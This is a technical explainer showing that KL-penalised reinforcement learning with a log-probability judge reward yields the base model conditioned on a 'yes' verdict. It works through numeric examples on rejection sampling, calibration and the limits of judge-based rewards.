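# Rewarding a language model with the log-probability of a judge's verdict: training as Bayesian conditioning on a judgment

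## Base models, judges and the KL penalty

Developers often train a language model using a second language model, the judge, to grade its answers. The first model drafts an answer to a prompt. The developer gives the judge the prompt and the draft, along with a question such as "Is this answer acceptable?", and reads off the probability that the judge's next word is "yes". That probability, or some function of it, becomes the reward, which training tries to increase. If the function is the logarithm, and training also penalizes drifting away from the original model, the best possible result is the original model's probability distribution conditioned on a "yes" from the judge.

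Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a similar method to train small models to solve mathematics problems. They showed the judge each attempted solution with a prompt that forced it to answer only "Yes" or "No". They took the judge's scores for those two words from a single run and turned them into a reward between 0 and 1, setting everything below a threshold to zero. Their reward is therefore a clipped probability rather than a log-probability, though their training did include a penalty for drift. They report that with a strong judge, this reward alone worked about as well as rewards computed from known correct answers.

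Many other systems discard the probability. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge outputs "True" or "False" for a criterion, and the reward is a fixed weight for "True" and zero for "False". A draft with a 55% chance of passing can then get the same reward as one with a 95% chance.

### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives the standard account. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood of a large body of text, which raises the probability the model gives to text people wrote. Most current models predict each token from the ones before it. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole output, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution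 over complete outputs y. Sampling an answer means drawing from that distribution.

The base model is the model that training starts from, and π0(y | x) is its distribution over outputs. The base model may already have had further training after pretraining. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on worked solutions before training it on rewards.

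To show the arithmetic, suppose that a prompt x has only three possible answers, A, B and C. For each answer y, the verdict probability p(yes | x, y) is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", and the log-probability reward r(x, y) is its natural logarithm.

| Output | Base probability | Verdict probability | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
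| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.105 |

The base model's most probable answer is the one the judge is most likely to reject. An answer with a verdict probability of 0.001 would get a reward of −6.908.

The reward is 0 when the judge is certain to accept an output, and it falls without limit as the probability of acceptance approaches zero. Multiplying that probability by ten always adds 2.303 to the reward, whether from 0.001 to 0.01 or from 0.1 to 1. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.105. The reward is therefore very steep among outputs that the judge almost surely rejects and nearly flat among those it almost surely accepts.

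### What reward alone does

Reinforcement learning here means sampling outputs from the model, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average of the rewards weighted by the model's own probabilities. In the example, the base model's expected reward is −1.60. A model that always answers C gets −0.105, the highest possible value, because putting any probability on A or B lowers it.

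Likewise, for a model with any number of outputs, if one output has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, because a learner that had tried every possible output, with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, would still end at a single output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

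In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) gave GPT-2, an early language model, a reward of 1 for any text containing a chosen word and 0 for any other text. One of the nine words was "Paris", which GPT-2 used in about 5 of every 10,000 samples before this training. Many ordinary sentences mention Paris, and a single mention earns the full reward. But when they trained the model only to maximise this reward, it converged on a narrow set of texts that repeat the word over and over. With "Vampire" as the word, the printed samples are long strings made up almost entirely of "Vampire", and one such string appeared 1,576 times.

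Repeating "Paris" earned no extra reward. Any distribution confined to texts containing the word scores a perfect 1, whether the texts are fluent or garbled, so the reward does nothing to preserve the base model's grammar or range. Repeating the word also makes at least one mention nearly certain, which probably helps the habit take hold during training. The failure differs slightly from the three-answer example, where the objective picks out C, because here a huge number of distributions tie for the best score and training happens to settle on a bad one. Korbak and colleagues list similar degeneration in work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

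### The penalty for drifting

The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0),

where π is the distribution of the model in training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)], summed over all outputs y.

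The KL divergence of π from π0 is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under π0, averaged over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence of π from π0 generally differs from that of π0 from π. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under π0.

The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises drift from the base model relative to reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) gives this penalised objective as the one used in post-training with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Three candidate distributions compare as follows in the three-answer example with β = 1.

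| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (base model) | −1.60 | 0 | −1.60 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | −0.11 | 2.30 | −2.41 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.03 | 0.24 | −1.27 |

Collapsing onto C now scores worse than leaving the model untrained. An even spread earns a good deal less reward than collapsing does, but it stays much closer to the base model, so it scores best of the three.

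*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general result that if the base model gives every output some probability, the penalised objective has exactly one best distribution, which also gives every output some probability. This rules out total collapse if the rewards are finite. A verdict probability of exactly zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, so that output gets zero probability. Even with finite rewards, there may be little variety, because some of the probabilities can be tiny. With β = 0.1, the penalty on always answering C shrinks from 2.30 to 0.23, and full collapse easily beats the other two rows of the table. This is why *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

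Khalifa and colleagues' experiments support this. Besides training on reward alone, they trained models with a KL penalty, on the nine words and on eight other targets such as topics and sentiment. The penalty helped, but training was unstable. When the reward was a classifier's label for "very positive" text, two sentences made up 7,978 of 10,000 samples from the penalised model. When the target word was "Wikileaks", none of the eight samples they print from the penalised model contains it. Either the penalty's coefficient suited neither task or training stopped well short of the best available distribution, but the samples alone don't show which.

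### Bayes' rule and calibration

Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities given evidence, connects this objective to a judge's verdict. Each hypothesis has a prior probability and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The revised probability of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses.

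Suppose 80% of an office's letters come from customers and 20% from suppliers, and 5% of the customers' letters and 60% of the suppliers' include an invoice. A letter arrives with an invoice. Multiplying each group's share of the letters by its invoice rate gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for customers and 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 for suppliers. These sum to 0.16, the share of all letters that include an invoice. Dividing each product by 0.16, a step called renormalisation, gives the posterior probabilities (those after the evidence). They are 0.04 / 0.16 = 25% for a customer and 0.12 / 0.16 = 75% for a supplier.

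For a language model, the hypotheses are the possible outputs, the prior is the base model's distribution over them, and the evidence is a "yes" from the judge. The likelihood is the judge's probability of "yes" given an output. The posterior's usefulness depends on whether the judge's numbers behave like probabilities.

The standard test measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A developer sorts outputs into bins by verdict probability, asks people which outputs are acceptable, and counts the acceptable ones in each bin. The figures below are invented, with 100 outputs in each bin.

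| Judge's probability of "yes" | Acceptable, calibrated judge | Acceptable, overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.2 | 20 | 35 |
| about 0.4 | 40 | 45 |
| about 0.6 | 60 | 55 |
| about 0.8 | 80 | 65 |

The judge in the last column ranks the bins in the right order but is overconfident, because its probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than the frequencies justify. A judge that gave all 400 outputs a probability of 0.5 would have the opposite defect. It would be perfectly calibrated, since half the outputs are acceptable, but useless for telling them apart. Calibration is a property of many verdicts together, so a single verdict of 0.8 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

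### Where the idea came from

Researchers treated rewards as evidence before large language models existed. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviewed work dating back at least to papers by Emanuel Todorov and Marc Toussaint in 2008 and 2009. This work introduces an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether an action was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Choosing actions then becomes conditioning on "yes". The exponential, which Levine concedes may look arbitrary at first, looks much less so when the reward is already a log-probability, because exponentiating it recovers the probability.

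Khalifa and colleagues applied a similar idea to text. They first defined a target distribution, the one closest to the base model that meets a given constraint, and then trained a model to approximate it. For a constraint such as "mentions Paris", the target is the base model's distribution with all texts that don't mention Paris removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also targets a Bayesian posterior. Their appendix illustrates this with a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive.

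Two years later Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the reward from the goal of training. They defined that goal as the base model conditioned on its output being good, and concluded that the reward has to be the log-probability that the output is good. They took "good" to mean better than a reference response, and got the probability from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

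*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the Bayesian reading as already familiar and extends it to prompts that contain worked examples. Log-probability rewards are now also used without a judge. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning by the log-probability that the model assigns to a known reference answer after that reasoning.

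## Why a log-probability reward leads to a conditioned base model

The even spread over A, B and C scored −1.27 on the penalised objective, better than either the base model or always answering C. Rearranging the objective reveals a distribution that scores even higher. The rearrangement holds for any reward and any positive β, so the derivation doesn't use the judge until the end.

### Rewriting the objective

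For a fixed prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)],

with both sums running over all outputs y. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This has nearly the form of a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the values π0 exp(r/β) don't generally sum to 1, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total fixes that. Call the total Z and the resulting distribution π*:

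Z = Σ π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

Now replace π0 exp(r/β) in the objective with Z π*. The probabilities in π sum to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on learning to reason from demonstrations, uses the same derivation. Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only distribution that attains the objective's maximum, β log Z.

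The divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is positive for every π other than π*. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging over outputs drawn from π gives −KL(π ‖ π*) on the left and at most 1 − 1 = 0 on the right.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* reaches the same answer with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π0) is the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

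### The exponential and the logarithm cancel

With the log-probability reward and β = 1, exp(r) is exp(log p(yes | x, y)), which is just p(yes | x, y). The optimum becomes

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) p(yes | x, y) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y | x) p(yes | x, y).

This is Bayes' rule, where Z makes the posterior sum to 1. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version in which the evidence is a written comment instead of a single word. If the reward is the log-probability that an output receives a given positive comment, and the penalty has weight 1, the optimum is the original model conditioned on that comment.

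For the running example, the calculation is short.

| Output | Base probability | Verdict probability | Product | Posterior | Posterior ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| Total | 1.0 | | Z = 0.30 | 1.0 | |

B becomes the most probable answer, although the base model gives A the highest probability and the judge is most likely to accept C. C's probability triples but started too low to overtake B's. A still has a fifth of the total probability, even though the judge accepts it only one time in ten.

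The posterior's expected reward is 0.2 × (−2.303) + 0.5 × (−0.693) + 0.3 × (−0.105) = −0.839. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.365. Subtracting the divergence from the expected reward gives −1.204, which is log 0.30, as the derivation requires. The reward minus log(posterior ÷ base) also equals −1.204 for each of A, B and C, which satisfies the condition from the calculus argument.

The other distributions fall short of −1.204 by exactly their KL divergence from the posterior.

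| Probabilities of A, B, C | Reward minus KL from base | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 (posterior) | −1.204 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.274 | 0.070 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (base model) | −1.600 | 0.396 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | −2.408 | 1.204 |

The reward can also be derived from the target. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rearranges the formula for π* to get r = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. For C, with β = 1, this gives log 3 + log 0.30 = −0.105, the reward in the original table. If a developer chooses the conditioned base model as the target and sets β to 1, the reward must therefore be the log-probability of "yes", up to a constant for each prompt. Wang and colleagues derived their reward this way.

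### What Z measures

When β = 1, Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that the judge outputs "yes" for a random answer from the base model. Korbak and colleagues similarly interpret Z for their reward as the probability that a random sample from the original model is inoffensive. Each prompt has its own Z, which a developer can estimate without training by sampling answers from the base model and averaging the judge's probability of "yes" across them.

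The acceptance rate limits how far conditioning can move the model. The posterior's expected reward minus its KL divergence from the base model equals log Z. The expected reward can't exceed zero, because no probability exceeds 1. So

KL(π* ‖ π0) ≤ −log Z.

In the example, the divergence is 0.365 and the limit is 1.204. The divergence equals the limit when the judge is certain to accept every output that the posterior can produce. Khalifa and colleagues' "Paris" target meets this condition, because a text either contains the word or doesn't. Z is about 5 in 10,000 there, so the filtered distribution's divergence from GPT-2 is log 2,000, or about 7.6.

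Conditioning also limits how much the probability of each output can rise. It multiplies that probability by p(yes | x, y)/Z, which can't exceed 1/Z, or 3.33 in the example. The probability rises if the judge is more likely to accept that output than an average one, and falls if the judge is less likely to. If the base model's answers are usually acceptable, conditioning changes little.

Luo and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the conditioned model is one of many distributions that tie for the best score on a yes-or-no test like the "Paris" one. The KL penalty selects the conditioned model because it is the closest to the base model of all distributions over passing texts.

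### Getting the posterior by rejection sampling

The posterior is also the output of a procedure that involves no training:

1. Draw an output from the base model.
2. Show it to the judge and sample a verdict, so that "yes" comes up with probability p(yes | x, y).
3. Keep the output if the verdict is "yes". Otherwise discard it and start again.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. A single draw produces output y and a "yes" with probability π0(y | x) p(yes | x, y), so each output's share of the kept outputs is proportional to this product. Out of 1,000 draws in the running example, about 600 are A, 300 are B and 100 are C. The judge accepts about 60 of the A's, 150 of the B's and 90 of the C's, so the 300 kept outputs are about 20% A, 50% B and 30% C.

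Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, base their account of conditioning on this loop. In one of their examples, a program draws random whole numbers from 1 to 180 until it gets one divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Six numbers pass (30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180), and each is equally likely to be the result. The chance of passing is 1 in 30, so the loop runs about 30 times on average, though no fixed number of repetitions is sure to be enough. They use the loop mainly to define a distribution, and expect practical systems to sample from it with faster methods.

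Rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws on average for each output it keeps, a standard result that *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) states for conditioning in general. The running example needs 3.33 draws, and getting one text that mentions Paris from GPT-2 takes about 2,000. A rejection sampler repeats this work for every answer, whereas a developer who trains the model does the extra computation once and then draws each answer directly.

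Training on the log-probability reward requires the probability of the judge's verdict, whereas rejection sampling requires only a sampled verdict. A single sampled verdict can't replace the probability, because a "no" would count as a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. One "no" would therefore rule out an output that the judge usually accepts. Luo and colleagues face this problem with human users, who can supply comments but not the probability of having made them.

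A judge that says "yes" to an output once may say "no" the next time. If the judge gave a fresh verdict on each kept output in the example, it would accept 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 54% of them, compared with 30% of the base model's outputs. Conditioning on a sampled verdict therefore filters less strictly than keeping only the outputs the judge rates above some threshold.

The discarded outputs also follow a posterior. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that drawing an output and then an observation about it yields an exact sample from the distribution conditioned on that observation, whatever it is. The discarded outputs are therefore exact samples from the base model conditioned on "no", which gives about 77% A, 21% B and 1% C. Mixing 30% of the "yes" distribution with 70% of the "no"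 distribution gives back the base model.

### What cancels and what can't appear

If a stricter judge halves every verdict probability, to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, the products fall to 0.03, 0.075 and 0.045 and Z falls to 0.15, but the posterior is still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Any constant factor on the verdict probabilities for one prompt cancels because it multiplies each product and their sum equally. Halving the probabilities subtracts 0.693 from every output's reward, which lowers every possible model's score by the same amount. Rejection sampling, however, now needs an average of 6.67 draws per kept output.

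The factor may vary between prompts but must be the same for all outputs to a given prompt. If the judge halved its probabilities only for long answers, the posterior would shift towards short ones.

Scaling the probabilities up would let rejection sampling use fewer draws, as long as no probability exceeds 1. Dividing all three by 0.9 raises C's probability to 1 and reduces the average number of draws from 3.33 to 3. Zhao and colleagues note that for a real model, this requires finding the highest verdict probability among all possible outputs, which is generally infeasible.

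Conditioning only reweights outputs that the base model can already produce. If a fourth answer, D, has a base probability of zero, its posterior probability is also zero, even if the judge is certain to accept it. A rejection sampler would never draw D for the judge to evaluate. Language models usually give every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so exact zeros are uncommon, but near-zeros behave almost the same way. If D had a base probability of one in a million and a verdict probability of 1, its posterior probability would still be only about three in a million.

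### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the derivation that aligning a language model involves two separate problems, which they call modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing the distribution that describes the desired behaviour. Inference means producing samples from that distribution or something close to it. A developer may choose a target that fails to capture what people want, or may choose a good target and approximate it badly.

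Rejection sampling can help tell these failures apart when the acceptance rate is high enough to make it practical. If the accepted outputs have the same fault as the trained model, the fault is in the target distribution. If only the trained model has the fault, training did not reach the target distribution.

Inference is hard because a language model writes one token at a time, while the judge grades the finished output. To sample from the posterior directly, the model would have to weight each candidate token by the average verdict probability over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Suppose B and C both begin with "The" and A begins with "No". The base model starts with "The" 40% of the time, and the average verdict probability after that start is (0.15 + 0.09)/0.4 = 0.6. After "No" it is 0.1. The posterior probability of starting with "The" is 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.30 = 0.8,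 which matches the combined posterior probability of B and C. This calculation is easy with three answers, but a real model has far too many continuations to add up.

Several methods approximate the same target:

- Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts the model's parameters to reduce KL(π ‖ π*). Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.
- Luo and colleagues collect outputs together with comments on them, then train a model to predict the output from the prompt and the comment. This reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), and needs only sampled comments. At run time, the user asks for an output that would earn a positive comment.
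- Zhao and colleagues train a helper function to estimate how promising an unfinished text is. They grow many texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the same copy-and-drop idea to AI agents built on models whose parameters they can't access. They take the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with the task's own reward instead of a judge's, and sample from it approximately without changing the model. Their method beat prompting alone on tests involving online shopping, simulated science experiments and a Minecraft-style crafting game. With enough computing power at run time, it also beat agents trained with GRPO. This supports separating the target from the training algorithm in practice, since the target stayed useful when they replaced training with sampling.

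### What the derivation assumes

The judge and the wording of its question must stay fixed, because changing either changes the likelihood. The base model must be able to produce at least one output with some chance of a "yes"; otherwise Z is zero and the posterior is undefined. β must equal 1, since any other value raises the likelihood to a power other than 1. The optimisation must also be exact, over all possible distributions. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may not be able to represent the posterior, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* cautions that practical algorithms often optimise only an approximation of the penalised objective.

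The base model in the penalty must stay fixed too. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, uses the result as the new base model, and trains again with the same judge. The second round multiplies by the verdict probabilities again, so the final model is the original one conditioned on two independent "yes" verdicts. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after the first round to about 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50 after the second, and C overtakes B.

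## What a "yes" verdict is evidence of

The number p(yes | x, y) is the probability that this judge, given this question and this output, produces the word "yes". Developers also treat it as the judge's credence, or degree of belief, that the output is acceptable. Training multiplies the base model's probabilities by the same number under either reading, but what the base model is conditioned on depends on the reading.

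### The verdict and the fact behind it

On the verdict reading, the evidence is that the judge ran and output "yes". The judge's probability for "yes" is by definition the likelihood of that event, so conditioning on the event is exact. The judge doesn't need to be calibrated, because the calculation involves no fact about quality. Even if the judge gave "yes" a high probability whenever an answer had an even number of letters, conditioning on its verdict would still produce a correct posterior.

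On the credence reading, the evidence is that the output is actually acceptable, so the right likelihood is the probability that it is. The probability the judge assigns to "yes" is an estimate of that likelihood, and the accuracy of the posterior depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

A training run can satisfy the verdict reading but fail the credence reading. In the running example, the target of 20% A, 50% B and 30% C is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on a "yes". Suppose the model's users would accept only one of the three answers.

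| The only acceptable answer | Acceptable share, base model | Acceptable share, target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 30% |

Correct conditioning on acceptability would give 100% in every row. The rewards and the trained model are the same in all three rows, so a developer can't tell from the training run which one applies, even though training makes the model worse in the first. A developer can check the verdict reading with the judge alone, but needs evidence from outside the judge to check the credence reading. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored their trained models with an evaluator that they had not trained against. That evaluator had learned from the same preference dataset as their reward model, so it could share any errors that came from the data.

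Published derivations sometimes switch readings. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) want to sample text with an attribute such as politeness. They start with a verifier that gives a text 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and they condition the language model on the set of texts that get a 1. Since real verifiers are uncertain, they then replace the 1 or 0 with an estimated probability, "in a slight abuse of notation". The formula looks the same, but the target distribution changes. If a verifier gave 1 to B and C and 0 to A, the target would be 75% B and 25% C. With the judge's probabilities, A gets a fifth of the total.

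Korbak and colleagues use the credence reading when they treat a log-probability of being inoffensive as conditioning on inoffensive text. This is correct if the probability is accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes KL-penalised training as an approximate Bayesian update in which the reward specifies the log-likelihood. That description fits either reading unless the evidence is specified. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) say that their likelihood comes from a neural model trained to approximate the true link between a text and an attribute. They add that multiplying the prior by any non-negative function of the text defines a target, even if the function isn't a probability. The target therefore exists under either reading, but describing it as "conditioned on acceptability" needs justification.

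That description also assumes that there is a settled fact about which outputs are acceptable. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from projects that trained models on human preferences. In one project, annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time and with researchers 77% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time in a second project, and with researchers 63% of the time in a third. Anyone who assigns a credence to an output's acceptability therefore has to specify whose acceptance they mean.

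### When good outputs are rare

Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs for some prompt are acceptable ("good") and the rest are bad, and that the judge accepts good outputs with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.05. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about 15% of the 585 accepted outputs are good. The conditioned model therefore produces good outputs about 15 times as often as the base model, but about 85% of its outputs are still bad.

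The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, uses the same numbers for a disease that 1% of people have, and finds that someone who tests positive has about a 15% chance of having the disease.

The share of good outputs in the target is low mainly because the judge accepts some bad ones. If the judge accepted every good output, the share would rise only to 17%. If it accepted bad outputs with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the share would rise to 48%. If 10% of the base model's outputs were good, the share would rise to two-thirds with the original judge.

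Developers partly choose the base rate when they define "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if it beats a reference response. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the reward, so about 15% of the base model's responses are more likely than not to count as good. A stricter reference would make good responses rarer and false acceptances more damaging.

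A "yes" can have many causes, and conditioning on it makes all of them more probable. Suppose 400 of the 9,900 bad outputs are polished but wrong, and the judge accepts them at the same rate as good ones.

| Kind of output | Number in 10,000 | Probability of "yes" | Accepted | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 15% |
| Polished but wrong | 400 | 0.9 | 360 | 62% |
| Plainly bad | 9,500 | about 0.014 | 135 | 23% |

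Conditioning multiplies the probabilities of good outputs and polished wrong ones by the same factor, about 15. The base model wrote four polished wrong answers for every good one, so the target distribution has the same ratio. In general, if the judge is as likely to approve a wrong answer as a good one, conditioning doesn't change their relative probability.

The target would also be 15% good if the judge gave every good output 0.9 and every bad one 0.05. A developer could then remove all the bad outputs by discarding everything that scores below 0.5. But no cut-off can separate the polished wrong answers from the good ones, because their scores are the same.

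### Why calibration is not enough

A developer who uses the judge's score as the probability that an output is good defers to the judge as an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a family of principles under which a person who learns an expert's probability should adopt it. Calibration justifies this deference to a judge, because 80% of the outputs that a calibrated judge scores at 0.8 are good. The principle for deferring to objective chances does not apply to people who have further information about the outcome. Likewise, a developer who has found an invented reference in an answer has no reason to keep relying on the judge's score of 0.9.

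A calibrated judge may still do very little. Let s be the verdict probability, and suppose that a fraction s of the base model's outputs with that score are good. The target multiplies the probability of each output by s/E[s], where E means the average over the base model's outputs. The share of good outputs in the target is therefore

E[s × s] / E[s] = E[s²] / E[s] = E[s] + Var(s) / E[s].

For a calibrated judge, E[s] is the base model's share of good outputs. Training increases that share by the variance of the scores divided by E[s]. If the judge gives every output the same score, E[s], the variance is zero and training on its verdicts changes nothing.

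The calibrated judges below all face a base model whose outputs are 30% good.

| Scores | E[s²] | Good share of target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every output | 0.090 | 30% |
| 0.2 for half the outputs, 0.4 for the other half | 0.100 | 33% |
| 0.1 for 60%, 0.5 for 30%, 0.9 for 10% | 0.162 | 54% |
| 0 for 70%, 1 for 30% | 0.300 | 100% |

The judges differ in discrimination, or how well their scores separate good outputs from bad ones. Finer discrimination always helps a calibrated judge. If one judge scores every output in a group 0.5, and a better judge scores half of them 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the average score is the same, but the average squared score rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

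The row with 54% is the running example. A, B and C each stand for a large family of similar answers, since a single answer is either good or bad. 54% is also how often the judge would accept the kept outputs a second time, because a calibrated judge's chance of saying "yes" equals the fraction of answers that are good.

Calibration guarantees that each family's total probability in the target equals its share of the base model's good outputs, which is 20% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. But the target also keeps each family's bad outputs, in the same proportion to the good ones as in the base model.

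Calibrating a judge can even slightly lower the share of good outputs in the target. Suppose the judge in the 1% example is always certain. It assigns probability 1 to a "yes" verdict for 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and probability 0 for all others. The target is then 15.4% good. A calibrated version would replace the 1s with 0.154 and the 0s with 0.001, the fractions of good outputs in the two groups. Its target is only 13.9% good, because a tenth of the probability now goes to outputs that the original judge excluded.

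Training a judge on labelled examples encourages both properties. Wang and colleagues point out that binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, is a proper scoring rule, so a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If a judge can't tell the outputs in some group apart and 30% of them are good, its loss is lowest when it reports 0.3 for all of them. It can lower the loss further only by finding a difference between them. A judge that has only been prompted may have had no such training on the question, so the developer has to measure its calibration.

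### Whether a calibrated judge stays calibrated

For a single prompt, a judge that is calibrated on the base model's outputs stays calibrated at the exact optimum of training. The optimal distribution multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so if 80% of the base model's outputs with a score of 0.8 were good, 80% of the optimal distribution's are too. The same is true of any reweighting that depends only on the score. If training changes the distribution in other ways, the judge could become overoptimistic about the trained model.

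It fails when the judge is calibrated only on average across prompts. Suppose the training data contain an easy prompt and a hard one equally often. On the easy prompt, 90% of base outputs score 0.8, and 85% of those are good. On the hard prompt, only 10% score 0.8, and 35% of those are good. Across both prompts, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are good, so the score looks perfectly calibrated.

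Suppose all the other outputs score 0.2. Conditioning renormalises each prompt's distribution separately, and raises the share of outputs scoring 0.8 from 90% to 97% on the easy prompt and from 10% to 31% on the hard one. Of all outputs scoring 0.8, the proportion from the hard prompt rises from a tenth to about a quarter. The proportion that are good drops from 80% to 73%, even though training has reached the exact optimum on both prompts.

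Inexact training can break calibration within a single prompt. Real training adjusts a network's general writing habits, which can favour some outputs over others with the same score. In the example of the polished wrong answers, a model that wrote only those would get the same reward per answer as one that wrote only good ones. The KL penalty does little to prevent the loss of good answers. With β = 1, the penalty is 3.00 for a model that keeps both kinds in their original ratio, 3.22 for one that writes only the polished wrong ones, and 4.61 for one that writes only good ones. A small error in optimisation could therefore reduce the share of good answers among outputs scoring 0.9 from 20% to zero without lowering the average score.

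### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

There are two standard rules for updating on uncertain evidence, and a judge's probability might seem to call for either. Richard Jeffrey proposed one in 1965, and Judea Pearl proposed the other, called virtual evidence, in 1988. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) illustrates the difference with an experiment that times a falling ball to estimate gravity. The recorded time is 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. If this means that the true time has a distribution centred on 0.5, Jeffrey's rule applies. If it means that the clock showed 0.5 and its readings scatter around the true time, virtual evidence applies.

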